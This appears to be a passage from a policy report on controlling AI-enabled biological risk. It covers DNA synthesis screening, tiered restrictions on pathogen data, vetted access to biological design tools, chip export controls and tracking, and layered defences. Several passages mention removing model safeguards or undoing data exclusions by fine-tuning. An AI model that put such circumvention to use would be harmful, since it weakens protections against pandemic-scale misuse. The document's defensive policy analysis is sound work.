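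Britain has published screening guidance for suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids and their customers (DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*). The European Commission has included screening in proposed biotechnology legislation, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers in China and proposes adding screening to the two governments' talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects some foreign suppliers to start screening anyway if the United States makes it a condition of selling there. That would work for large exporters but not for firms that sell only in their own country.

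### How much a partial screen achieves

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of them to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Suppose the industry just meets these targets, so that one supplier in five doesn't screen, and say one in ten of the rest misses the sequence. Someone without credentials who orders from a random supplier would then succeed about 28% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and ten such attempts would succeed at least once 96% of the time. Screening is therefore much more useful if the first refusal leads to a report and a visit from the police. It doesn't stop someone who knows which suppliers don't check, so Sentinel also recommends that companies and governments avoid revealing which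 ones they are.

### Five levels of data

AI models that work with biological data learn from measurements as well as from published text. In *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed sorting new data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data, and restricting the upper four.

| Level | Kind of data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
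| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity the holder logs |
| 2 | Measurements of how animal viruses behave, such as which species they infect | Users whose identity the holder has confirmed |
| 3 | Measurements of how human viruses behave, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for the particular use, inside a trusted research environment |
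| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones | Users who pass a further screening first, with the tightest monitoring |

Developers have already tried leaving such data out. The protein model ESM3 had viral proteins withheld from its open version, and the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. Both models did badly on tests about the missing viruses. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, written for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, adds that the open version of ESM3 and the first Evo model lost little of their general ability. Leaving out the data is a much better tradeoff than a safeguard that also blocks harmless questions.

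However, some of Bloomfield's co-authors undid the exclusion by training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, which made it better at predicting other such viruses. The experiment supports the proposal because it shows that the data matter, but it also shows that anyone with the weights and the data can undo the exclusion. Rivera therefore thinks excluding data works only if the developer also controls the weights.

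Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict the data instead. If access to the measurements needed to retrain a model for dangerous uses were limited, a developer could publish the model's weights with less worry. Few other proposals address open-weight models after release. The group also argues that data are a good thing to control because computing and code are easy to get, while good biological measurements take money and expertise to produce.

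The main objection is that much of the data is already public. Rivera lists some of the databases on which developers trained many of the leading tools, and anyone can download them. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and would cover only new data, so their plan depends on new measurements adding a lot to the public data. They suspect the measurements will, because it is hard to predict how a virus behaves from its genome alone. But they concede that several models predict a virus's fitness from sequences without such measurements, and that the levels would need revising if this works widely. As an example of a model that relies on sequences, they cite an earlier version of a study that *Science* published in August 2026. In the published study, AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, which infect only bacteria.

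Bloomfield and colleagues' rules for running the scheme address complaints about how the NIH controls access. NIH committees can take months to consider a request, and researchers who are refused have little chance of appeal. The scheme would have an independent Pathogen Data Board, fixed deadlines and a neutral body to hear appeals. Its rules would bind every scientist, whereas many American research rules, like the new DNA policy, bind only those with government money. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, and officials would lift the restrictions on a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak.

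All this would do much less about a general-purpose chatbot, which learns most of its biology from papers and textbooks.

### Tools that do one job

Biological design tools predict the properties of molecules, such as a protein's shape, or propose new molecules, such as a protein that will stick to a given target. Carter and Butchello sort these tools into four risk levels by how much they could help someone who misused them. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact belongs at the lowest level, and one trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments at the highest. A tool may also move up a level if it was trained on unpublished experimental data, proposes designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

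The checks on people who want the full model become stricter at each level:

- At level 1 there are none.
- At level 2 the developer confirms an email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a real interest in such tools.
- At level 3 it also checks the person's identity, perhaps by video call, and looks for evidence of scientific work such as publications.
- At level 4 it also looks at the project itself, for example by reading the grant or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

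Licences for the upper two levels would forbid sharing the tool. These checks are modelled on those used by DNA suppliers but are less strict, because a tool produces only a design.

A specialist tool is easier to gate than a chatbot. It covers one subject, so somebody can decide once how dangerous it is, whereas a general-purpose model has too many uses to assess this way. Someone refused access loses only that tool, not help with everything else. Most users are scientists, whose publications and colleagues a developer can look up. There are also few users. If a tool has 5,000 and each takes twenty minutes to check, one person can do the work in a year. Monitoring is simpler too, because a request outside the tool's usual work stands out.

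Rivera argues that managed access was nonetheless the wrong control for the tools of 2025. Security specialists hadn't agreed which abilities of these tools were dangerous, so a developer couldn't know which tools to restrict or whom to refuse. Access through an API also prevents scientists from adapting a model to their own problem or checking its makers' claims. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, researchers complained that even the journal's reviewers hadn't seen it. Other scientists had already spent effort rebuilding the previous version as an open program. And academic groups, which make many of these tools, can't afford to host them.

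The first objection has weakened. The month Rivera's paper appeared, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published a detailed scheme for rating the tools, and Carter and Butchello drew on it to list ways that eight types of tool could be misused. They admit that nobody has yet settled how best to test a tool or assign its level. Cost remains a serious obstacle. Their interviewees described hosting fees, legal fees and staff turnover, and they want funders to pay for shared platforms. Rivera would use the US national laboratories, although one interviewee doubted that scientists abroad would trust a platform run by the US government.

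Rivera also shows why regulators can't identify risky tools simply by the computing used to train them. A 2023 order by President Biden, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models. AlphaFold 3, which predicts shapes, took 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train. RFdiffusion designs proteins that don't exist in nature and may be the more worrying of the two. It took 2.14 × 10²⁰, about 640 times fewer. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a third of that speed, one chip could train RFdiffusion in about a week.

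### Chips

Controls on chips can't stop someone from training a model that needs one chip for a week, but they matter for the largest models. Biden's order set the threshold for general models at 10²⁶ operations. At the same speed, 10,000 H100s would take almost a year to reach it. A server with eight of these chips weighs about 130 kilograms and uses up to 10 kilowatts, so a company would struggle to hide 10,000 chips.

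Advanced chips have most of the features that access controls require. A few companies make them, each chip has a serial number, and officials can use measured performance to define which chips to restrict. But manufacturers can design chips to stay within the limits. After the United States restricted exports in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, which complied because it had slower connections between chips. The government tightened the limits a year later.

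The controls track chips well until they are sold but poorly afterward. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. They said its workers had put an invented company's labels on the chips. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips.

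If the 140,000 were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in 25 days. Smuggled chips probably end up scattered among many buyers, which makes them less useful for a single training run, but a porous control can still let through a lot of computing power. The estimate is wide partly because chip buyers, unlike laboratories with select agents, have mostly not had to keep an inventory that inspectors can check.

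Chip tracking, one of the measures that congressional leaders agreed in December to put into the defence bill, might help. A server at a known place can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, and can't be in China. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the exporter would then know which buyer to visit.

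Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip is, not what it is computing or who is renting it from abroad. Commerce's November rule on data centres is meant to close that gap.

### Gates after the answer

RAND researchers led by Steph Guerra have combined several of these controls in a strategy against a biological attack on the scale of a pandemic. It has four parts:

- limiting access to dangerous information, through model safeguards and vetted access
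- keeping materials from people who would misuse them, for instance by screening DNA orders
- detecting misuse early
- responding quickly to an attack and identifying who did it, so that others are deterred

Guerra reasons that an attacker with an answer from a model would still have to get materials, make and test something, and release it, and could fail or be noticed at each step. She also assumes that people will find a way around any single safeguard, on closed models as well as open ones.

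The argument for screening materials gets stronger as models spread, because a classifier protects only the model it is attached to. A DNA supplier checks an order the same way whether the customer got the idea from Claude, from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, or from a textbook. The supplier doesn't need to read anyone's conversations, and it has far fewer customers than a chatbot does. Rivera replies that DNA screening is one of the last checkpoints before someone could build something harmful, so a mistake there leaves little time to correct it. That is a good reason to keep the earlier controls as well.

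If three independent controls each stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in eight would get past them all. But it is doubtful that the controls are independent. Vetted access to a model and a DNA supplier's customer check both rely heavily on a person's institution, so a scientist with a real post and bad intentions could use that post to pass both. Detection and attribution don't depend on credentials, and Guerra thinks they might slow down a state with a weapons programme, which model safeguards alone wouldn't.

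Attribution can be slow, though. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators established only later that the cases lay along a line downwind of a military plant. A government has less to fear if it expects years of doubt about who was responsible.

The strategy suits biology because someone has to use the model's answer to make something physical. The thief who wants the dental clinics' records doesn't have to make or order anything. Once a model has written a working attack on the booking system, the next control he meets is the clinics' own security.
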